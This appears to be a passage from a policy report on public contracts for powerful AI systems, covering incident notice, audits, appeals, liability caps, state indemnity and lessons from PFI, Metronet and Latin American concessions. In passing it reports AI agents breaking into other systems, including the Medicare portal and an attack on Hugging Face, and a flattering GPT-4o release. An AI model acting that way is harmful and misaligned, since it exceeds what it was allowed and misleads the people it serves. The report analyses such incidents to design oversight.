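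The deadline should start when anyone working for the developer has reasonable grounds to suspect an incident, not when its lawyers have confirmed one. This will produce false alarms. If an official spends two hours checking each of 20 notices a month, that takes 40 hours, which is worthwhile to hear about a real breach a month sooner. The developer would immediately save all related logs and update the ministry daily.

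The clause should also cover incidents elsewhere involving the same model. If an agent broke into another customer's system during a test, the ministry would want to know before its own agents did something similar. Developers will object that this reveals other customers' secrets, but they can describe the behaviour without naming the victim.

A contract can't protect people who aren't party to it. Services Australia could not have enforced a notice clause in another ministry's contract with OpenAI, so only a law can require developers to warn every organisation their systems harm.

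### Audit and information rights

Public auditors need their own right to see the developer's logs, test results, incident reports and accounts, and to interview its staff. The right should extend to subcontractors and last for several years after the contract ends, since many complaints arrive late. Auditors also need to run their own tests on the live system, but they rarely need a copy of the weights, and a developer could reasonably refuse to provide one. The difficulty is mostly staffing, because access to the logs is little use to an audit office with too few people who understand them.

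People can use public registers to find out that a system exists. British government departments have to publish records of certain algorithmic tools that influence decisions about the public, including what each tool does and who is responsible for it. These entries go out of date easily, and people can't judge from a description whether a system works. The ministry could add the current version, the latest error rate, the number of incidents and the number of decisions it has reversed on appeal, and update the entry whenever it accepts a new version.

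Freedom of information laws let people request information that the government has not published, but companies can claim commercial secrecy. Under British law, a request to a ministry also covers information that a contractor holds on its behalf. The ministry can withhold information if releasing it would harm the contractor's commercial interests, but only if the public interest in secrecy outweighs the public interest in disclosure. The equivalent American exemption has no balancing test, and in 2019 the Supreme Court made it easier for companies to use. The parties can avoid many disputes by listing the confidential items in the contract, with a reason and an expiry date for each. For example, the price of computing might stay secret for two years, while error rates and incident reports would be public from the start.

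### Reasons, appeals and whistleblowers

A claimant needs reasons specific enough to challenge. If the system recommends refusing a benefit, the decision letter should state which rule the claimant failed to meet and what evidence showed it. A language model can write a convincing explanation of any answer, including a wrong one, so an official should check that the stated evidence exists and supports the decision. The claimant should then be able to appeal to someone who decides the case afresh without seeing the system's recommendation.

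Secrecy can also hinder accountability. In February 2025 the European Union's highest court ruled, in a case about credit scores, that people are entitled to an explanation of how an automated decision used their data. A company that claims trade secrecy must give the disputed information to a court or regulator, which weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the person's interest in an explanation.

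Appeals are especially important when the system is used to detect wrongdoing. Suppose 200 of the ministry's 40,000 monthly claims are fraudulent. If the system flags 90% of the fraudulent claims and 1% of the honest ones, it will flag 180 fraudulent claims and 398 honest ones, so more than two-thirds of the claims it flags will be honest.

Most people who get a wrong decision won't appeal. If the system gets 800 claims wrong in a month and one claimant in ten appeals, at least 720 mistakes remain. After each successful appeal, the ministry should therefore search the logs for similar mistakes and correct them too.

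Some faults never show up in an appeal or an audit because only the developer's staff know about them. American law protects employees of most federal contractors from retaliation if they tell Congress, an inspector general or certain other officials about gross mismanagement, lawbreaking or a substantial danger to the public. It doesn't protect them if they go to the press, and it excludes intelligence agencies. The ministry could give the developer's engineers a confidential contact outside both organisations and bar the developer from using non-disclosure agreements against them. This still relies on people risking their careers. Roll spoke out about Horizon 11 years after he left Fujitsu.

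### The White House accord

American developers have promised to let outsiders check their work. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed what the White House calls an accord on "super intelligence". *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Trump called it "morally binding", but according to NDTV Profit it is voluntary and no court can enforce it. He also said he would name someone to oversee it. On 4 October he put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new "Super Intelligence Force", Gizmodo reported.

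In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to having outside evaluators embedded in the company, and Altman pledged the same for OpenAI. Auditors usually examine records after the event, but an embedded evaluator could see a worrying test result the same day and ask whom the company had told. In the Medicare case, that might have cut much of the month-long delay between OpenAI's discovery and its email.

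Either kind of outsider may depend on the company for access and perhaps for pay, and may have signed a confidentiality agreement. A company can also withdraw a voluntary commitment when it becomes inconvenient. The ministry can partly solve these problems by writing the commitments into its contract. The developer would have to keep an external auditor for the full five years, send the ministry every report uncut within ten days, let evaluators talk to the ministry without asking the developer first, and explain any decision to replace them. If the developer broke these terms, the ministry could deduct money or end the contract.

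### Caps on liability

Most suppliers insist on a cap on their liability. If the ministry's contract capped the developer's liability at one year's fees of $120 million, and an accident did $500 million of damage to the ministry, the ministry would bear the remaining $380 million. The cap in the American standard clause covers only the cost of removing a system, so it would not settle how much the developer owes for an accident.

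A cap of this kind binds only the ministry and the developer, so anyone harmed can still sue the developer. In the United States, though, the developer may have a defence. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the Supreme Court ruled that a military contractor isn't liable for a design defect if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the contractor warned the government of dangers that the contractor knew about and the government didn't. The last condition gives contractors a reason to disclose dangers. But an output specification leaves the design to the developer, who might then find it hard to show that the government approved reasonably precise specifications. It is also unclear how far the defence applies beyond military equipment.

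Insurance can cover ordinary accidents but not the largest ones. Suppose there is a one in 100,000 chance each month of an accident that does $50 billion of damage. The expected loss is $0.5 million a month, or $30 million over five years, which is half of the developer's profit. Yet the developer could not pay the full $50 billion, and probably no insurer would promise to. A cautious developer might turn down the contract, while a reckless one would accept it and go bankrupt if the accident happened, leaving the victims with very little. They would also get very little if the developer's liability were capped.

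### State indemnity and the Price-Anderson Act

The United States faced this problem with nuclear power. In the 1950s private insurers would cover a reactor for no more than $60 million, and manufacturers were unwilling to build reactors if their liability was unlimited. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 added $500 million of government indemnity (a promise to pay claims on the company's behalf) and capped total liability at the combined $560 million.

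The act also covers the Energy Department's contractors, including those that run its laboratories. If a nuclear accident at a laboratory harms the public, the department pays the claims against the operator and its suppliers up to a limit. Congress set the limit at $10 billion in 2005, and it has since risen with inflation. Congress decides whether to provide more than that. The department pays even if the operator was grossly negligent, because otherwise victims might wait years while lawyers argued about fault.

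This arrangement makes the work insurable and lets universities and smaller companies bid for it. It also gives victims a payer that won't go bankrupt. The most careful developers might accept a ministry's contract to run a powerful AI system only on similar terms.

The objection is that indemnity, like insurance, can make a contractor less careful. In the earlier example, a developer with full indemnity would save money by skipping the safety check, while one that had to pay for the damage would keep it.

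Congress accepted part of this objection in 1988, when it let the Energy Department fine indemnified contractors for breaking nuclear safety rules, even if no accident followed. The maximum fine was $100,000 a day for each violation and has since risen with inflation. Managers and employees who knowingly break the rules can also face criminal charges. At the original rate, skipping the check for a 30-day month could cost the developer $3 million, which was enough to deter it in the earlier example.

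The 1988 law exempted from fines several non-profit operators, including the University of California at Los Alamos. Congress ended that exemption for new contracts in 2005 but limited a non-profit's fines to the fees it receives in a year. Fines also depend on clear safety rules, which the nuclear industry has had decades to develop. AI developers have hardly any safety rules that a court could enforce.

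Owners of commercial nuclear reactors now pay for most of their own accident coverage. Each buys private insurance, and if an accident costs more than that insurance covers, every reactor owner in the country has to contribute. This gives them a reason to worry about each other's safety. Five AI developers could create a $10 billion fund in the same way by each promising $2 billion, but with so few members, the fund would be weak if an accident bankrupted one of them.

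A combination would probably work best for the ministry. The developer could pay the first $100 million of any damage and insure the next $150 million, and the state could cover the rest. The state would pay victims promptly whatever the cause, but could recover its money from the developer if the developer had hidden an incident or switched off a safeguard. The state should charge for the indemnity, because free cover would be a hidden subsidy. In the $50 billion example, a fair price for the state's share would be about $500,000 a month, and the state could raise it for a developer that failed its inspections.

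## Where earlier public contracts stop being a guide

Most of the clauses a ministry would borrow for an AI contract come from contracts for buildings, roads, prisons and laboratories. Those contracts worked well under certain conditions and often failed without them. A powerful AI system meets those conditions only in part, and how fully depends on what the ministry uses it for.

### Five conditions for a long contract

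HM Treasury's *PFI* (2003), a review of the Private Finance Initiative, lists what successful projects had in common: the authority could specify the results it wanted, the technology was stable, and private firms had the expertise to deliver. Lux and colleagues add that the government must be able to buy competitively and enforce the contract for many years. Failures also have to stay small enough to repair, and the authority needs a realistic way to leave the contract.

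| Condition | A school building | A powerful AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Stable needs | Pupils will still need classrooms in 25 years | Claims will still need processing, but officials will keep finding new uses |
| Checkable results | An inspector can measure the temperature | Outages leave records, but poor judgement may not show until an appeal |
| Several bidders | Many builders and maintenance firms | A handful of leading developers, with more choice for simple tasks |
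| Contained failures | A burst pipe closes a few classrooms | One faulty version can affect every customer at once |
| Credible exit | The council keeps the building and hires another firm | The ministry can change models, but has to test and adapt the new one |

The evidence on whether the ministry's needs are stable is mixed, because its basic task changes much more slowly than the technology. An output specification suits that situation fairly well, since it leaves the method to the contractor. But the Institute for Government's *Private finance models for infrastructure* lists making the specification harder for the government to change as a possible advantage of outsourcing a whole project, because such changes often cause delays and extra costs. A ministry that is still learning what an AI system can do would want to change the specification often.

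Competition is strong before the contract starts. In 2025, four developers offered their systems to American agencies for a dollar or less. Competition weakens once officials have built one system into their work. The Pentagon found a second developer within hours of its break with Anthropic, but allowed itself up to six months to remove Anthropic's system, Claude.

Some AI failures are easy to contain. OpenAI began withdrawing its flattering version of GPT-4o three days after releasing it, far less time than it would take to rebuild a badly designed hospital. But nobody can undo a break-in like the one at the Australian Medicare portal. Earlier contracts for public buildings such as schools are therefore a much better guide for a system that only drafts text for officials than for one that acts on other computers by itself.

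### Why Britain stopped using PFI for IT

The closest precedent for an AI contract is probably the British government's attempt to buy computer systems through PFI. In July 2003 HM Treasury announced a "presumption against" using PFI for future IT projects. The presumption allowed exceptions, and the Treasury kept PFI for schools, hospitals and other large buildings.

It had reviewed 61 completed building, transport and defence projects and found that almost nine in ten were ready on time or early. It also approached 16 IT projects that were already running and received full replies from 11. Three-quarters of the IT projects met or exceeded their users' expectations, about the same share as for the other projects, but only 22% were delivering at least 80% of the benefits their managers had defined. The published percentages fit eight or nine answers per question, so the 22% probably represents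 two projects.

The Treasury's reasons are more persuasive than its numbers. Technology changed too quickly for an authority to specify its needs years ahead. Computer systems were so closely tied to a department's other work that it was hard to tell whether the department or the supplier had caused a fault. Departments often couldn't replace a failed supplier in time, which weakened their position in negotiations. The Treasury said this problem hadn't occurred in the vast majority of the 440 other PFI projects then operating.

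Costs and financing were also different. In a typical IT project, equipment and software made up less than a third of the cost, and most of the rest went on running the service. The equipment wore out or became obsolete before the usual ten-year contract ended, so the supplier had to replace it. Outside lenders rarely took part, so suppliers had to pay for months or years of development themselves, which kept smaller firms from bidding, and no bank checked whether the plans were realistic.

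Nearly all of this applies to the hypothetical ministry's contract. The main exception is that AI models from different developers are easier to replace with one another than the custom-built systems of 2003 were, because they all accept requests in ordinary language. The ministry's tests, instructions and staff habits are harder to transfer to a new model.

PFI was not the only reason for the poor results. The Treasury cites a 1995 American survey in which only 16% of software projects finished on time and on budget. POST's *Government IT projects* (2003), a report for the British parliament, lists recent difficulties at the Passport Office, the Inland Revenue and several other bodies. It quotes the chairman of the Public Accounts Committee, who called a new system for magistrates' courts "one of the worst IT projects I have ever seen".

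Of the more successful projects, 54% had renegotiated their contracts after signing to make them more flexible. A ministry should therefore expect to revise its AI contract and agree at the start how revisions will be made. The Treasury planned to replace PFI with several types of IT contract, with different degrees of flexibility and different ways to divide the risk.

### How Metronet's risk returned to the state

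The Treasury regretted the lack of outside lenders in IT projects because lenders with money at stake usually examine them carefully. Metronet had such lenders, but they did not protect the public.

In 2003 Metronet took over maintaining and modernising about two-thirds of the London Underground under two 30-year contracts. A public company, London Underground, continued to run the trains. The government wanted private firms to do the building work because two recent Underground projects had gone more than 30% over budget. According to the National Audit Office's *The failure of Metronet* (2009), the work was expected to cost at least £8.7 billion in the first seven and a half years.

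The contracts were meant to put much of the risk on Metronet. London Underground paid it a regular charge that varied with the reliability, capacity and condition of the service. Each of Metronet's two companies had to pay the first £50 million of any cost overrun in each seven-and-a-half-year period. The public sector would pay the rest only if an independent arbiter decided that an efficient company would have spent the money too. Metronet's five shareholders had invested £350 million, and the government expected them and the lenders to watch the costs.

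Neither group had enough reason to do so. The shareholders were also Metronet's main suppliers, so Metronet's cost overruns could be extra income for them. Transport for London, the city's transport authority, had guaranteed 95% of the debt. The banks had lent £627 million but had only £31 million at risk, and they had already received about £30 million in fees and interest margins. If the guarantee had covered half the debt, the banks would have had over £300 million at risk, though they would also have charged more for the loans.

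London Underground couldn't monitor the costs effectively either. It had no breakdown of Metronet's budget for the stations, and Metronet's own managers struggled to get figures from their suppliers. The specification for modernising a station was only 600 words long, which led to constant arguments about what it included. In October 2005 Metronet forecast that it would overspend by £62 million. The forecast rose to £1.2 billion four months later and to £1.8 billion by March 2007.

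Metronet asked for an extra £551 million for one year. The arbiter provisionally allowed £121 million, and in July 2007 Metronet went into administration, a form of insolvency. No private firm bid to take over the work. Trains still had to run, so Transport for London lent the administrators money and took over the business in May 2008. By then the national statisticians had moved Metronet into the public sector for accounting purposes, according to the Select Committee on Transport's *Second Report*.

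The Department for Transport provided £1.7 billion to help repay the guaranteed debt. Most of that was not wasted, since the public had received new track and refurbished stations. The National Audit Office put the direct loss to taxpayers at between £170 million and £410 million, or 4% to 10% of what an efficient company would have spent. The estimate relies on extensive assumptions and leaves out the delays passengers suffered. Transport for London claims it saved an estimated £2.5 billion, "now and in the future", but it had opposed the contracts from the beginning.

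The National Audit Office mainly blamed Metronet's management and did not judge whether a partnership was the wrong choice. Tube Lines, which had the contract for the other lines, chose its suppliers by competition and had to pay the first £200 million of extra costs. It was still operating when Metronet failed, which supports the view that better terms would have helped.

The department bore the largest financial risk but was not a party to the contracts and could not directly see how Metronet was performing. UK Parliament's *Committee publishes report on failure of Metronet* (2010) adds that the department had ignored a clear warning in 2004 against "hands-off" oversight. An AI contract could easily repeat this mistake. If the finance ministry promises to cover the losses from a catastrophe while the benefits ministry manages the developer, the finance ministry needs its own right to see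 the logs and inspect the safeguards.

### Renegotiation in Latin America

A contractor can return its risk to the public by failing, or by asking for better terms once the authority depends on it. In *Granting and Renegotiating Infrastructure Concessions* (2004), the World Bank economist Guasch studied more than 1,000 concessions that governments in Latin America and the Caribbean awarded between 1985 and 2000. He counted a renegotiation only if it significantly changed an important term, such as prices, investment or service standards, in a way the contract had not provided for.

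| Concessions | Share renegotiated | Average time after the award |
|---|---|---|
| All sectors | 30% | 2.2 years |
| All except telecommunications | 41.5% | Not given separately |
| Transport | 55% | 3.1 years |
| Water and sanitation | 74% | 1.6 years |

These contracts were supposed to last 15 to 30 years, yet 85% of the renegotiations took place within four years. On average, the renegotiations left users worse off. Renegotiation was much less common in telecommunications and energy, and Guasch thinks competition is part of the reason. A government that can buy from another operator has less to fear when one threatens to leave.

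Competitive bidding alone did not prevent renegotiation. Only 8% of the concessions that governments awarded without it were renegotiated, far below the overall rate. This is probably because some bidders offered unrealistically good prices to win and planned to renegotiate later, while firms that negotiated directly got comfortable terms from the start. The dollar-a-year AI deals carry a similar risk that developers will seek better terms later.

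Suppose an interruption costs the public $2 million a day, as in the earlier example, and the ministry needs 60 days to bring in another supplier. The developer could then demand up to $120 million extra, a full year's fees, before the ministry would rather lose the service. If a weaker model could process 60% of the claims in the meantime, that limit would fall to $48 million. If a second supplier could take over everything in a week, it would fall to $14 million. The ministry can therefore justify paying for a back-up it never uses, because having one also strengthens its position in negotiations.

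Guasch's findings apply only partly to AI contracts. Some of the concessions he studied ran into currency crises, which hurt operators that earned local currency but owed foreign debt. Water companies also couldn't take their pipes away, so governments could exploit them, for instance by cutting the prices they were allowed to charge before an election. Guasch reports that this kind of risk can add 2 to 6 percentage points to the cost of capital. An AI developer invests little in any one ministry and can take most of that investment elsewhere, which makes it harder to exploit but also makes its threats to leave more believable.

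Renegotiation helped British IT projects but hurt Latin American water users, so the ministry should make it easy to renegotiate the service but hard to raise or otherwise change the price. For example, the contract could let either side propose a new use or test at any time, but allow a higher fee only if an independent expert has checked the developer's accounts and confirmed that its costs have risen for reasons outside its control.

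### What a threat to leave is worth

The ministry can also threaten to end the contract, but the threat is weak if the developer doesn't need the money. Anthropic's agreement with the Pentagon was worth up to $200 million over two years. In February 2026 the company's revenue was running at about $14 billion a year. Even if the Pentagon had spent the full $200 million in one year, that would have been only about 1.4% of Anthropic's revenue at that rate.

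The profit at stake was even smaller. If a developer keeps 10% of what a government pays it, as in the hypothetical ministry's contract, losing $200 million of business costs it $20 million. A company with $14 billion in revenue can easily give that up to uphold a principle, win a better customer or avoid trouble. Anthropic also stood to lose the prestige and useful experience that a government contract brings, but refusing the Pentagon's terms may have impressed some of its other customers and employees.

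An authority with more to spend has more influence. If 20 ministries the size of the hypothetical one bought together, their $2.4 billion a year would equal 17% of the same revenue. Most developers would work hard to keep a customer of that size. But a single joint contract would leave all 20 ministries dependent on one developer, so they would do better to negotiate together and divide the work between two developers.

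A national government has much stronger powers outside the contract.

| Power | What the developer could lose | What limits its use |
|---|---|---|
| Ending the contract | The fees from that contract | The authority needs a replacement |
| Excluding the developer as a supply chain risk | Defence work, including work through other contractors | Court challenges, which have produced conflicting rulings |
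| Requiring an export licence | Sales of a model to all its customers, as in June 2026 | A doubtful legal basis, and harm to other users |
| Compelling the developer to supply its model | Control over its own terms | Courts have not decided whether the law allows it |

A developer earning $14 billion a year earns about $38 million a day, so an order that stopped all its sales would cost it the full value of the Pentagon agreement in just over five days. The June order stopped only two models, so it cost Anthropic much less per day, but even a partial stoppage can cost a developer more than losing a government contract.

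These powers are badly suited to everyday contract management. If a developer delivers its logs late, a ministry can't respond by asking for an export ban. The ministry usually doesn't control these powers, and another department may use them in a way that cuts off the ministry's own service. If a government uses them often, developers will treat public contracts as risky and raise their prices, as the investors Guasch studied did. A government in a smaller country may not have these powers, because the developer's staff, computers and main customers are abroad.

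The ministry therefore needs modest sanctions it can impose by itself, such as fee deductions and break points. These won't give it much influence over how the developer trains its next model, because that depends mainly on the customers who provide the other 98 or 99% of the developer's revenue.

### What is new about an AI system

Model weights can be copied, which changes the usual rules about taking back an asset. When an authority takes back a PFI building, the company no longer has it. An authority that takes a copy of a model deprives the developer of much less, so any compensation after a default could be far lower. But a thief can also copy the weights, and the theft can go unnoticed because the originals are still there.

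Copying also spreads faults. Suppose ten ministries use ten unrelated systems, each with a 1% chance of a serious failure in a given month. There is about a 10% chance that at least one fails, but almost no chance that all ten do. If the ministries instead use copies of the same model and the fault is in the model, there is a 1% chance that all ten fail together. Failures are then rarer but much harder to contain, because no ministry has a working system to lend another.

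A model's behaviour is also hard to predict, even for the people who run it. HM Treasury's basic rule is to give each risk to the party best placed to manage it. The rule works for unstable ground, because a builder can drill test holes and estimate the cost. Nobody could have estimated the chance that hundreds of OpenAI's agents would join an attack on Hugging Face. If neither side can estimate a risk, the developer will either charge a great deal to accept it or accept it without meaning to pay.

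Earlier public contracts also involved uncertainty. Nobody knew the condition of some of the Underground's tunnels and embankments when Metronet took them over, and its budget included £360 million for extra costs. But engineers can survey a tunnel and rely on the findings for years, whereas test results for an AI model may no longer hold after its next update.

Contractors have long known more about their work than the governments that hire them, and this problem is more severe with AI developers. Guasch lists it among the main reasons operators could demand better terms, and London Underground suffered from it for years. In Metronet's case, though, the arbiter could order the company to hand over its figures and could compare its costs with those of similar companies. Far fewer people can judge whether a developer has trained and tested a leading model properly, and most of them work for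 developers. Even the developer may not understand why its model behaves as it does, so a right to the developer's information can't give the government everything it needs to know.

### The comparison with weapons

Defenders of contracting out can reply that governments have worked for 80 years with weapons laboratories and defence manufacturers, which also have few competitors, work in secret and handle things that could kill millions of people. The United States still hires contractors to design its nuclear weapons, and none of those weapons has ever caused an accidental nuclear explosion. By this argument, governments should contract for powerful AI systems as they do for nuclear weapons rather than as they do for schools.

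The reply is right that a lack of competition and a risk of catastrophe don't rule out a contract. It also identifies methods an AI contract can use, such as security clearances, government inspectors on site and state indemnity. But the weapons record is less reassuring on cost and everyday safety. Los Alamos's operator caused a waste accident that cost the government far more than the fee it withheld from the operator, and the armed forces have depended on manufacturers to maintain aircraft they already owned.

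The comparison is weakest on the government's power as a customer. The government owns the weapons laboratories' sites and equipment and decides what they work on. Lockheed Martin, the largest American defence contractor, gets more than 70% of its sales from the US government, while the Pentagon agreement accounts for at most 1.4% of Anthropic's. Lockheed depends too heavily on the government to walk away, and it needs permission to sell fighter aircraft abroad. An AI developer decides what to build next and builds mostly for other customers.

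Secrets have leaked from weapons laboratories too. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, gave the Soviet Union details of the plutonium bomb, and the first Soviet bomb closely followed that design. But the Soviet Union still needed reactors and factories to build it, and the work took four years. Someone who steals a model's weights needs only suitable computers to run it, which companies rent out by the hour.

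Governments also keep a weapon design in service for decades, which gives inspectors time to learn its weaknesses. Inspectors of an AI system would have that time only if the government kept the same version in service.

A government would probably have to pay for a model's training, as well as its use, to have as much influence over the developer as it has over a weapons laboratory. A single leading training run in 2028 would cost 33 times the maximum value of the Pentagon's agreement with Anthropic, based on a projection by Abecassis and colleagues.
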